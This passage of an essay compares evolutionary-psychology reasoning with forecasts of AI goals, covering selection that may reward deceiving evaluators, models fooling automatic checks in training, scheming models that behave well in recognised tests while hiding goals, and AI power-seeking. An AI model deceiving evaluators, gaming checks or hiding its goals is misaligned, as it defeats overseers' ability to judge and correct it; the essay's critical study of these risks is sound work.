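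A developer may be unable to tell whether a model is deceptive, whereas a breeder can see whether a dog bites. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris considers AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide which ones receive resources. He finds that if deceiving the evaluators makes a system more successful than its real abilities alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Boudry and Friederich object to such arguments on the grounds that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but if training accidentally rewards a little deception, as Cotra expects, selection by human evaluators could then increase it.

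*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a condition for the opposite result. In normal times, AI systems that serve humans leave more copies than systems that serve themselves if

rB > c

where c is what serving humans costs a system in lost copies, B is the reward humans provide, and r is roughly how well they direct it to the systems that serve them. The condition looks like Hamilton's rule, but r no longer means relatedness. If B is 10 and c is 4, r has to be above 0.4. If humans reward all systems equally, r is zero and serving them is only a cost. Systems that serve humans can still survive when rB is less than c, provided that humans help them in particular to recover from occasional disasters. The result again depends on whether people can tell which systems deserve the reward.

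### The five premises applied to AI

Cotra and Carlsmith predict AI goals using the same form of argument as evolutionary psychologists. They start from a selection process, ask what a successful model would need, and predict a goal that nobody has yet observed. Their argument therefore depends on the same five premises. The evolution analogy by itself is not a forward inference, because it does not predict what AI systems will want. It is used only to argue that they will not want their training objective, just as humans do not want fitness.

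The premise that the problem existed as described is much better supported for AI, because developers have the training data and the program that calculates the reward, whereas nobody recorded our ancestors' social life. Developers can still describe the objective wrongly, for example as "help the user" when training rewards whatever pleases the raters. The grain problem also remains, and anyone forecasting a future system's goals has to guess how developers will train it.

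There is also better evidence for AI models than for evolved minds that selection could change them and did. Training adjusts all of a model's parameters, and developers can watch its score rise. Subrena Smith's matching problem mostly disappears too. If a model's parameters stay fixed after training, people use the same model that training produced, so nobody has to show that it descends from an ancestral version.

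It is harder to predict which way a model will respond. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and a language model first learns its behaviour from human text. In Anthropic's experiment, telling a model that cheating was acceptable greatly changed what it learned from the same rewards. The starting point can therefore affect where training leads, so Rellihan's point about landscapes with many peaks applies to AI as well.

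When this inference is applied to AI, its weakest premise is that any solution to a given problem needs certain design features. Evolutionary psychologists derive those features largely from what ancestors could not know, such as who shared their genes. A highly capable model has fewer such gaps in its knowledge. It may be able to work out what its raters want and give it to them, whether it aims to help them, to get reward or to gain power later.

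Task analysis therefore predicts a model's abilities better than its goals. A model that writes long, working programs must have some way of keeping track of what each part does. Its success is much weaker evidence of why it writes them, and this evidence weakens further as the model gets better at judging what will score well. The goals of very simple models may be easier to forecast, because these models can succeed only by following cues that were reliable in training.

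AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists in ruling out rival hypotheses, because they can train the same model twice and change only one thing, whereas psychologists cannot raise the same child both with and without siblings. Langosco and colleagues used this advantage when they moved the coin in some of the training levels. But a model that schemes would behave well in any test it recognised, so good behaviour in tests may not rule scheming out. Psychologists rarely face this difficulty. The students who solved Cosmides's puzzles, for example, had no obvious reason to hide how they thought.

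The last premise is that researchers find the predicted features when they test for them. AI researchers can run thousands of tests on identical copies of an existing model, which no psychologist can do with a person. However, a result for one model may not apply to the next. Humans are one species with a fairly stable design, and the Shiwiar, for example, looked for cheats as often as Harvard students did. AI companies keep changing their data, objectives and methods, and much of GPT-4's difficulty with rare tasks had disappeared in o1. Researchers also can't directly test a system that nobody has built.

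### The same form with different reliability

Two arguments can have the same form without being equally reliable. Suppose an AI forecaster is 95% confident of the description of the training objective and 95% confident that training responded to it, but only 40% confident that success requires the predicted goal. Confidence in the forecast is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 ≈ 36%

These numbers are only illustrative, but the result is lower than the 51% from giving each of the three premises an 80% chance. So someone can know far more about the selection process and still make a less reliable prediction.

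Reliability also varies within each field. Hamilton's predictions about wasps concerned animals that still faced the problem that had shaped their behaviour. AI forecasts come closest to this when they concern situations similar to training. For example, if a model often stumbles on ways to fool an automatic check during training, further training will probably make it fool the check more often.

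The prediction that an AI system will seize power is more like the ovulatory shift hypothesis. In both cases, researchers explain why a behaviour would be useful, but do not show that every successful mind would behave that way. Usefulness alone cannot justify much confidence that an AI system will seize power. The prediction could still be true, and the possible harm may justify precautions even if its probability is low.

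AI researchers could measure how reliable such forecasts are, which evolutionary psychologists cannot easily do with only one human species to study. One group could train several hundred small models with different data and rewards. Another group, told only how each model was trained, could predict what it would do when circumstances changed. The share of correct predictions would give the success rate that evolutionary psychology lacks. Applying that rate to far more capable systems would still require assuming that they acquire goals in the same way, and a system able to recognise a test and hide its goals might not.
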